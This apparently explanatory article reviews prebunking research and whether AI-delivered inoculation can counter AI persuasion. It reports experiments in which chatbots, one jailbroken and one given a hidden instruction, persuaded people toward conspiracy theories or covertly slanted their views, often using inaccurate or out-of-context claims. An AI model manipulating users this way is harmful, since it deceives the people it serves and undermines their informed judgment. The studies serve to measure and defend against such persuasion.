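# Prebunking delivered by AI as a defence against AI persuasion

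## What prebunking is and what it would mean for an AI to deliver it

Prebunking is any measure that prepares people for misleading persuasion before they meet it. For example, a health agency might explain why a vaccine rumour is false before it spreads, or a teacher might show a class how advertisers exploit fear. Most of the research concerns one form, inoculation, which is modelled on vaccination. People see a weak version of a misleading argument along with the reasons it fails, in the hope that they will resist stronger versions later. Social psychologists developed the idea in the early 1960s. More recently, researchers have applied it to online misinformation, and since 2024 some have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write and deliver the inoculation.

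The main reason to use AI for prebunking is speed. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, identify expert labour as the bottleneck in conventional prebunking. Somebody has to spot each new rumour, write a version of it weak enough to be harmless, and refute it, while the people who spread rumours produce new ones cheaply. But AI also makes deceptive text, images, audio and video cheap to produce, as Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Two questions are therefore whether AI-delivered prebunking could protect whole populations, and whether it would protect them from AI persuasion, meaning messages or conversations that an AI system produces to change what people believe or do.

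### McGuire's theory

The theory began with beliefs that nobody disputes. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people mostly protect such beliefs by avoiding counterarguments and seldom collect reasons for them. Like a body raised in a germ-free environment, a belief protected this way has no defences against a strong attack, even though the person is sure of it. McGuire reasoned that more supporting arguments do little to help, because they seem to belabour the obvious and the person has no motive to take them in. A small attack provides that motive, and the refutation that comes with it provides material for a defence. In a companion paper, McGuire wrote that the weakened counterargument should stimulate the person's defences without overcoming them.

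Psychologists call the motivating ingredient in prebunking "threat". In *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, Compton (2021) argues that threat is a person's realisation that a belief is vulnerable, and that a warning is a feature of a message that can produce this realisation. A counterargument can also produce it without any warning. More threat does not bring more resistance; threat seems only to need to reach a threshold.

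McGuire tested the theory on 168 Illinois students and four health truisms, among them that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive message gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational message mentioned two objections and took them apart. The attack then built up two objections at length, either the same two or new ones. These were the average beliefs on a 15-point scale when the defence came before the attack:

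| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.44 | 9.94 (either set of objections) | 9.94 (either set of objections) |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Supportive arguments alone produced the strongest belief before the attack but very little protection against it. Refutation alone protected almost completely against the objections it covered but not at all against new ones. Some of these averages come from as few as 24 students, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones fit the theory. McGuire suspected that refutation failed against new objections because of timing. Two earlier studies had left days between defence and attack and had found such protection, perhaps because people need time to gather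 arguments of their own.

A modern replication supports the central claim, though the results varied by topic. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) reran the first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, who were exposed to the attack two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Inoculation clearly protected belief in a statement about investing in education, but for one about antibiotics, inoculated students did not do significantly better than students with no defence.

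McGuire set two limits on his findings. He doubted that they would carry over to openly controversial beliefs, whose holders already know that they are under attack. However, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (Zhou and Shen, 2024) reviews later successful inoculations on genetically modified food and vaccines. McGuire also warned that he had tested only one type of attack, an authoritative-sounding text that people had to read, and that his findings might not apply to attacks by peers or by an authority in the room. This second limit matters more for AI persuasion, because a chatbot that answers objections is arguably closer to a person in the room than to a text.

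### An inoculation message taken apart

van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, describe a 19-second video that ran as an advertisement on Instagram. It contains a warning that people on social media may try to manipulate the viewer's emotions. It also contains a weakened example, the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". The example is weak because hardly anyone will believe it, and because it appears next to a warning. The remaining part of an inoculation is the refutation. For a headline like this one, a refutation names the trick and explains it: this is fearmongering, and the word "terrifying" is standing in for evidence. Nobody needs to argue about yoga or cancer.

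McGuire's messages had the same parts but a different target. In his defence of the yearly check-up, he first said that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. He then mentioned an objection, such as that routine visits would swamp medical facilities, and refuted it in detail. This is issue-based inoculation, which protects against particular false claims on one subject, whereas the yoga video is technique-based and protects against a manipulation technique on any subject.

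Technique-based prebunking is attractive because one video might cover thousands of claims that its makers never heard of. Fransen and colleagues object that it is no longer the process McGuire described. His treatment gave people reasons for a belief they held, while a lesson on techniques trains them to recognise manipulation, and a person may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. Studies that test only recognition therefore don't measure whether a belief survived an attack.

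Inoculation also varies in how much work people have to do. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, distinguishes passive inoculation, in which people read or watch a ready-made refutation, from active inoculation, in which they produce counterarguments themselves, often in a game or quiz. Writing a rebuttal is also active, and so is arguing with a chatbot, but a user who only types "ok" in reply is in effect receiving passive inoculation.

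Forewarning and debunking are easy to confuse with inoculation. Forewarning tells people that someone may try to persuade or mislead them, without giving an example or a refutation. It can work alone. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a synthesis of research on such warnings, cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones. It also notes that a warning that reveals a message's topic and stance can make people more resistant or more susceptible. Debunking corrects a false claim after a person has met it. Its known weakness is continued influence, which means that people who have accepted a correction still rely on the false claim more than people who never met it.

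In practice, prebunking and debunking overlap. By the time a campaign against an election rumour starts, part of its audience has already heard the rumour, so the same message prebunks it for some people and debunks it for others.

### What "AI-delivered" can mean

In the simplest arrangement, an AI system writes a fixed text that everyone reads. Linegar and colleagues did this for five rumours about the 2024 US election. They gave a language model an article endorsing a rumour, a set of official answers to common questions about election security, and a prompt asking for an inoculation article. They revised the prompt until the output needed no editing, then reused it for the other rumours. This method produces issue-based inoculation without most of the writing time, and officials can still review the full text before it is published.

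An AI system can also supply the presenter. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, joined 93 AI-generated clips into a twelve-minute Hindi video for women in suburban India with little schooling. The presenter, a woman, voices a false belief as a neighbour might, rejects it and explains what is true. The researchers made two versions with the same script, changing only her appearance. A few years ago, this would have meant hiring and filming a second presenter. The video is debunking, since its ten beliefs were already common in the community, but the method could also be used for prebunking, and it suits people who cannot easily read an article.

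The most ambitious form is a conversation. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot called Forty that acts as a debate partner and leads the user to rehearse refutations. Unlike an article, it can respond to what a particular person thinks. However, the person must keep typing, and nobody can check in advance everything the chatbot will write. Whether the conversation is worth these drawbacks is an empirical question. Szabó and colleagues compared it with reading and writing exercises, and the 2026 trial by Linegar and colleagues compared an article with a chatbot that covered closely matched content.

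### What the defence has to withstand

Most trials use false posts or articles as the attack. In a typical procedure, used by Szabó and colleagues, participants rate their certainty about a true statement, go through the inoculation, rate it again, read a polished five-paragraph text arguing that the statement is false, and rate it a third time. The smaller the fall between the second and third ratings, the better the defence held. This kind of text cannot adapt to the reader, so even a good reply to its second paragraph does not change the third.

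An openly persuasive chatbot is harder to defend against. AIhub, a website that reports on AI research, describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which voters had a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side. Such a chatbot can reply to the counterarguments that people learned from an inoculation. A lesson on fearmongering is also little help against a chatbot that stays polite and offers facts and figures, some of which may be wrong. But a person who can see that the chatbot is taking sides already has a kind of forewarning.

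Persuasion can also be slipped into ordinary chatbot use, as when someone asks where to vote or what a tax proposal would do and gets a slanted answer. A June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, roughly a quarter of all adults use them every day, and about four in ten use them to search for information. Inoculation theory assumes that a person at some point notices an attack and defends against it, but someone who gets a slanted answer to a practical question may never notice.

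### How to read the effect sizes

Trials measure belief on different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In the experiment by Fransen and colleagues, belief fell 0.82 points less in the inoculated group than in the group with no defence. The falls had an SD of about 2 points, so the effect is roughly 0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated student's belief fell less than that of about 66% of the unprotected students. The effect is smaller, 0.28 SD, when only the final beliefs are compared (11.51 against 10.91, with an SD of about 2.1).

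Other trials count correct answers and report the effect in percentage points. If 40 of 100 people in a control group spot a manipulative headline and 50 of 100 in the treated group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. The same difference is also a 25% relative increase, which sounds more impressive.

An intent-to-treat estimate averages over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who ignored it. About 12% of the users whom the yoga advertisement reached watched at least half of it. If a video watched at that rate raises correct answers by 10 points among those who watch and does nothing for the rest, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.12 × 10, or 1.2 points. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign needs the 1.2-point figure. The 10-point figure measures the video's effect on people who pay attention, and it is harder to estimate fairly because people who choose to watch may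 already have been better at spotting manipulation.

### The conditions for protection at scale

Losses of this sort multiply. If a campaign reaches half of a population, 12% of those people watch, and half of the watchers still remember the lesson when the attack comes, then 3% of the population has any protection at all, before anyone asks how strong it is. For AI-delivered prebunking to work as a defence of whole populations, all of the following have to be true:

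- AI persuasion moves people enough, in the settings where they actually meet it, for a defence to be worth building.
- Prebunking improves discernment, the ability to tell reliable from unreliable content. A mere response bias, a general leaning towards calling items false, would not do.
- The effect survives outside the laboratory, among people who are scrolling and never agreed to take part in a study.
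- Protection lasts until the attack arrives, if necessary with a booster (a short later reminder), and there is enough cross-protection, meaning resistance to claims or subjects that the inoculation did not mention.
- Prebunking still works when an AI system writes it, presents it or holds the conversation.
- It holds against an AI persuader that can answer back, as well as against a fixed article.
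- It reaches enough people, including those most open to the persuasion.
- Automating it does less harm than the persuasion it prevents.

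## How strongly AI persuades, in experiments and in ordinary use

When people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot, a conversation of less than ten minutes typically moves their opinion by about ten points on a 100-point scale. When a chatbot could only work its arguments into replies to people's everyday requests over eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed. How much persuasion prebunking has to counter depends on which of these situations is closer to how people will actually encounter AI persuasion.

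### What a willing conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side. Those who initially disagreed with that side moved an average of 15.2 points.

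The experiments covered 707 issues, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of topic. The researchers count 76,977 participants, while *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports more than 42,000, presumably because some people took part more than once. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

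Votes are a tougher test of persuasion than policy opinions, since most people already have a preferred candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. For the American experiment, they recruited 2,306 citizens and told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based while promoting either Trump or Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Roughly 1 in 25 American participants went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them; according to The Spokesman-Review, about 1 in 10 did so in Canada and Poland. The effects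 were weaker but still present after a month (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). All of these results come from survey answers that nobody checked against ballots.

Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, yet their views still shifted. Forewarning therefore does not make people immune to AI persuasion, although warnings can weaken the effect, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

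### More facts, and less accurate ones

None of this took clever psychology. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, and the one that people worry about most, tailoring arguments to the individual, did the least:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.50 |
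| A second model picks the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 |

The result in the second row is a reason to doubt that the big AI companies can keep persuasion in check. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most. Using its predictions raised the effect of a small Llama model, whose weights anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

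The successful changes all added information to the conversation. Across the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling persuaded less than facts and evidence, and appeals to the listener's moral values persuaded less than the bare instruction. The number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, but this is a correlation across experimental conditions, because nobody randomised the number of claims directly.

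When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 otherwise, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Even accurate claims can mislead by omission, as David Rand, an author of both sets of experiments, told AIhub.

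For issue-based inoculation this is awkward. A message that refutes two objections, as McGuire's did, leaves some twenty claims in such a conversation unanswered.

The amount of text also explains why chatbots now persuade better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it disappeared. The AI advantage also extended to behaviour. In another of their experiments,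 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

So a chatbot that can write at length is more persuasive than any human McGuire could have recruited, while one limited to short messages is about as persuasive as a very well-trained human.

### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

Political opinions are seldom simply true or false, so these experiments say little about whether the truth has an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested that with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for it or against it. The researchers ran the experiment three times, first with a jailbroken version, meaning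 one whose safety training they had undone, then with the standard version, and finally with the standard version plus an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. These are the average changes in belief:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbroken | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
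| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

With no instruction to be accurate, the AI was on average no more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. OpenAI's safeguards made no real difference, as the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the jailbroken one. In the first experiment, however, arguments against a theory produced shifts of 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 8% for arguments in favour.

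Two features of the design limit how far these results generalise. The study had no control group without a persuasive conversation, so the numbers measure change from each person's own starting point. The researchers also kept only people whose first rating lay between 25 and 75, who have the most room to move in either direction. Committed sceptics would presumably be harder to persuade.

The accuracy instruction reduced persuasion in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began by endorsing the theory and went on to reject it as it brought in accurate facts. When it did keep promoting the theory, the effect was still about two-thirds smaller than with the standard model. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or took out of context to suggest something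 false. The instruction is a useful safeguard for a company that wants its chatbot to be honest, but an attacker who runs their own model can leave it out.

A corrective conversation also worked. After the jailbroken model had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. But the conditions for debunking were ideal. The correction came within minutes and covered exactly the claims participants had heard, and they had to answer questions showing that they understood the deception. Outside a study, people misled by a chatbot usually have no one to tell them. Costello and colleagues also corrected everyone immediately, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

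The results also suggest that people may not notice this kind of attack. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them, thought its arguments were stronger, and did not see it as more biased. They also came away trusting AI more.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these people discussed the topic at issue because researchers paid them to. To see what happens when people aren't paid to do this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a full chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it. After giving users four weeks to get used to the platform, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

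For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone. The instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

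Hidden persuasion moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21. The effect of hidden persuasion on attitudes is about as large as that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate.

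This is in large part because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the group still saw no mention of basic income in eight weeks, and it appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

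### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Rare exposure is only the smaller part of the explanation, however, on the researchers' own numbers. They estimated the effect on people who received the argument by dividing the intent-to-treat estimate by the share of people whom the instruction caused to receive it, which gives 0.034 / 0.51, or roughly 0.068 SD (with rounding). This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never met the argument, which seems safe. Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and people who received the argument still moved only a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

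A lack of persuasive skill doesn't explain the rest. In a separate experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, discussed basic income openly with online participants and shifted their views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. Too little repetition doesn't seem to explain it either. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to make the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

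The most likely explanation is that the chatbot could write so little about basic income each time. The sentences that mentioned it had a median total of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared in the middle of an answer to another question. If chatbots persuade by piling up facts, two sentences have room for very few, and the chatbot also had few chances to raise the subject.

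But the timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect straight away, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. If the effect of the open conversation faded to about 40% after a month, as it did for conversations with GPT-4o in the British experiments, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to 0.14. Hidden persuasion would then look about four times weaker, rather than ten. Recent exposures do appear to have had a stronger effect. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those reached was also about 0.14 SD. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact and people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how fast the effect of the open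 conversation faded, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

The result may not fully carry over to other topics and operators, because most of the design choices made hidden persuasion easier than it would normally be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, the topic fits into everyday questions about work and money, and the researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems, so a company that wanted to change minds about abortion would have almost no natural openings.

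Because the chatbot was told to stay subtle, the experiment may understate how persuasive a company could make one. A company could tell its chatbot to argue at length, or train it to persuade instead of just instructing it, but it would run a greater risk of discovery. Even two sentences at a time made users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it.

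The more serious gap is that Velez and colleagues did not test conversations in which people bring up politics themselves. In these conversations, the chatbot does not have to introduce the subject, and its replies can be any length. According to Anthropic figures that they cite, 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Even at that low rate, a hundred million conversations would include about 10,000 such requests. Velez and colleagues also did not test what happens when outsiders plant falsehoods in the sources that a chatbot uses.

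A prebunking campaign that halved the effect of this kind of hidden persuasion would reduce it by only 0.017 SD, which hardly any trial could detect. Halving the effect of an open conversation would reduce it by 0.18 SD, which is well worth doing, but only people who have such conversations would benefit.

### Posts, texts and coordinated accounts

Some AI persuasion reaches people who never asked for a conversation, most simply through posts or articles written by AI. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 4,829 people in which reading such messages changed attitudes, even on policies as polarised as an assault weapons ban.

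Studies disagree about how much less AI persuades without back-and-forth conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Their result is probably more reliable, because their far larger sample was better able to detect such a difference. Even in their study, the message alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation.

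These effects may be smaller in ordinary use, because participants in an experiment read what the researchers put in front of them. If only 12% of the people a persuasive post reaches read it properly (the share that watched at least half of the yoga advertisement on Instagram), the average effect falls from 7 points to less than one. An attacker can make up for some of this by posting repeatedly, at almost no cost. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. But we can't tell from that growth how many of the posts try to change anyone's mind, or how many people pay attention to them.

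Campaign texts are better documented. In the 2026 US midterms, a growing number of campaigns used AI systems to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that these systems can manage thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Although the campaign makes first contact, it still needs a voter who is willing to engage. A human usually writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

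Most voters who receive campaign texts don't get into a conversation. Vector Political, a firm that sells campaign texting, told NPR for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It said 10% to 20% of the people who engage exchange ten or more texts, which would make 2,000 to 6,000 long conversations, or at most about one for every 400 texts sent. The firm has an incentive to make its figures sound impressive, so the true rates are unlikely to be higher.

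The medium also removes much of what makes chatbots persuasive. Convos, another such firm, advises campaigns to have their bots write one sentence and then ask a question. With messages that short, the elite debaters were as persuasive as the AI. California and North Dakota also require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a bot, which is a kind of forewarning.

Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning (summarised in Hedrih, 2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*). Simon notes that this includes the cost of reaching people. But Chen and colleagues also found that traditional methods currently scale better, which fits the reply rates, since a campaign can pay to send more texts but not to make more people want to chat.

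Evidence is scarcest for coordinated AI accounts, where one operator runs many false personas that post and reply as if they were ordinary people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These reports establish that the practice exists, but they don't show whether it persuades anyone.

These accounts may well persuade better than a chatbot on a company's platform. They can join discussions that are already political, whereas the chatbot has to wait for a user to mention a subject like the economy. They can write at length once someone answers. Readers also take them for fellow citizens, so they aren't prompted to be suspicious, as they might be with an openly partisan chatbot. McGuire said his experiments did not cover this kind of attack by apparent peers. The experiments on posts and conversations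 give a rough idea of how such an account could affect a person who pays attention to it, but they don't show how many people would pay attention or how much the effect grows when twenty accounts seem to agree.

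## How much prebunking helps, and whether it sharpens judgment or only adds suspicion

In laboratory experiments, people who have just been inoculated find misinformation less credible than other participants do. Researchers agree on this but disagree about why. Inoculated people may have become better at telling reliable content from unreliable, or they may just doubt everything a little more. Doubt alone would be a poor defence for a whole population, because most of what people read is true.

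### The pooled laboratory results

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 experiments with 42,530 participants. Two-thirds of the experiments took place in the United States. Most of them measured the effect straight away, by asking participants how credible they found a set of posts or headlines, or how willing they would be to share them. These are the pooled effects in standard deviations:

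| Outcome | Experiments | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility of misinformation | 31 | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.23 |
| Credibility of real information | 26 | +0.20 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| Discernment when judging credibility | 12 | +0.20 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Willingness to share misinformation | 12 | −0.35 | −0.79 to 0.09 |
| Willingness to share real information | 11 | +0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
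| Discernment when sharing | 8 | +0.18 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

A gain of 0.20 SD in discernment means the average inoculated person told real information from misinformation better than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if inoculation had no effect.

The estimated effect on sharing misinformation is not reliably different from zero, apparently because of a single experiment. When Lu and colleagues left out one experiment at a time, the effect shrank to as little as −0.12, with a much narrower interval of −0.17 to −0.07. Inoculation probably makes people less willing to share misinformation, but by much less than 0.35 SD.

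Inoculation made people find real information more credible, whereas added suspicion alone should have lowered its credibility. Almost all of the increase came from issue-based inoculation, which raised the credibility of real information by 0.40 SD, probably because these messages tend to state the facts as well as refute the falsehoods. Technique-based inoculation, which most games and short videos use, left it roughly unchanged (+0.04 SD).

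One reason to distrust the exact numbers is publication bias, which arises when journals favour striking results and researchers shelve weak ones. Lu and colleagues looked for it with a method called trim and fill. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so if weak results seem to be missing, the method adds imaginary studies to restore the balance. It added 14 studies on the credibility of misinformation, which shrank the effect from −0.36 to −0.14, and 7 on real information, which shrank that effect from 0.20 to 0.04. It added none on discernment. The method is crude when studies differ as much as these do, so the −0.14 suggests that the original effect may be overstated but isn't a reliable corrected estimate.

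The other reason is that the meta-analysis contains mistakes. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked it against the original studies. They concluded that it should have excluded at least 11 of its 31 experiments on the credibility of misinformation, mostly because these had measured something else, and at least 11 of its 26 on real information. Six sets of data came from the wrong experimental groups, and three studies had implausible sample sizes. In a *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explained some of the coding rules but did not revise the main estimates. One of these rules adds to the problem because it counts scores that mix true and false items as measures of misinformation credibility.

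A newer preprint, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, gives some reassurance about the first row of the table. It pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants and estimates that prebunking reduces the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 SD and willingness to share it by 0.23 SD. But both outcomes concern only misleading content, so people who had merely become more suspicious of content in general would also score well.

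### Separating judgment from suspicion

Psychologists separate sharper judgment from added suspicion using signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft never misses one, but is no better at telling aircraft from noise than an operator who reports nothing. To measure an operator's skill, you need to know both how often they report real aircraft and how often they mistake noise for aircraft.

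For misinformation, the two quantities are the hit rate H, the share of false items that a person flags as false, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of true items that the person wrongly flags. The theory assumes that every item seems false to the reader to some degree. False items seem more false on average, but some true items seem more false than some false ones. In the simplest version, the degree of apparent falseness follows a bell curve for each kind of item, and the two curves have the same width. The reader flags every item whose apparent falseness is above some threshold.

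Suppose that the curve for true items is centred on 0 and the curve for false items on d′, measured in standard deviations, and that the threshold is at t. Let z be the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.7) = 0.52, with the same values below zero for 0.4 and 0.3. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t, which gives two formulas:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F), the distance between the two curves.
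- Bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2, which equals t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves.

A higher d′ means better judgment, while a lower c means that the person flags things more readily. (Some researchers count accepting a true item as the hit, which reverses the sign of c.) Here are three invented groups:

| Group | False items flagged (H) | True items flagged (F) | d′ | c |
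| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Group A | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Group B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Group B has become better at telling true items from false ones. Group A is no better at this than the controls and has only become readier to call any item false. In an experiment that showed people only false items, the two groups would appear to have improved equally.

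The harm from group A's suspicion depends on how common false items are. If people see 1,000 items, 50 of them false, the controls flag 30 of the false items and 285 of the 950 true ones. Group A flags 35 false items and 380 true ones, so it catches 5 more false items than the controls but wrongly doubts 95 more true ones. Group B also catches 5 more false items, and it doubts no more true ones than the controls do.

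This drawback is much smaller in a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told GPT-4o to use facts, about 38% of its checkable claims were inaccurate. Of 100 such claims, group A would catch about 4 more false ones than the controls and wrongly doubt about 6 more true ones. So general suspicion might be tolerable if people felt it only towards a chatbot trying to persuade them, but it is a bad thing to teach news readers.

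People also start out more suspicious than gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries judged news. Participants rated true news as far more accurate than false news, by 1.12 SD, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Getting people to accept more true news therefore offers more room for improvement than getting them to reject more false news.

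### The reanalysis of two games

The best-known challenge to inoculation concerns two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players take the role of fake news producers and gather followers using six techniques, such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 with three techniques. The researchers behind the games had reported that players became better at spotting misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of those researchers' papers.

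Players had rated the items on seven-point scales, which allows a better measure of discrimination than d′. You treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, work out both rates for each, and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 if a person is guessing and 1 if they are never wrong, and it does not depend on the impressions following bell curves. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled the changes from before to after the game, in eight sets of results from players and five from control groups, who had played *Tetris* or nothing:

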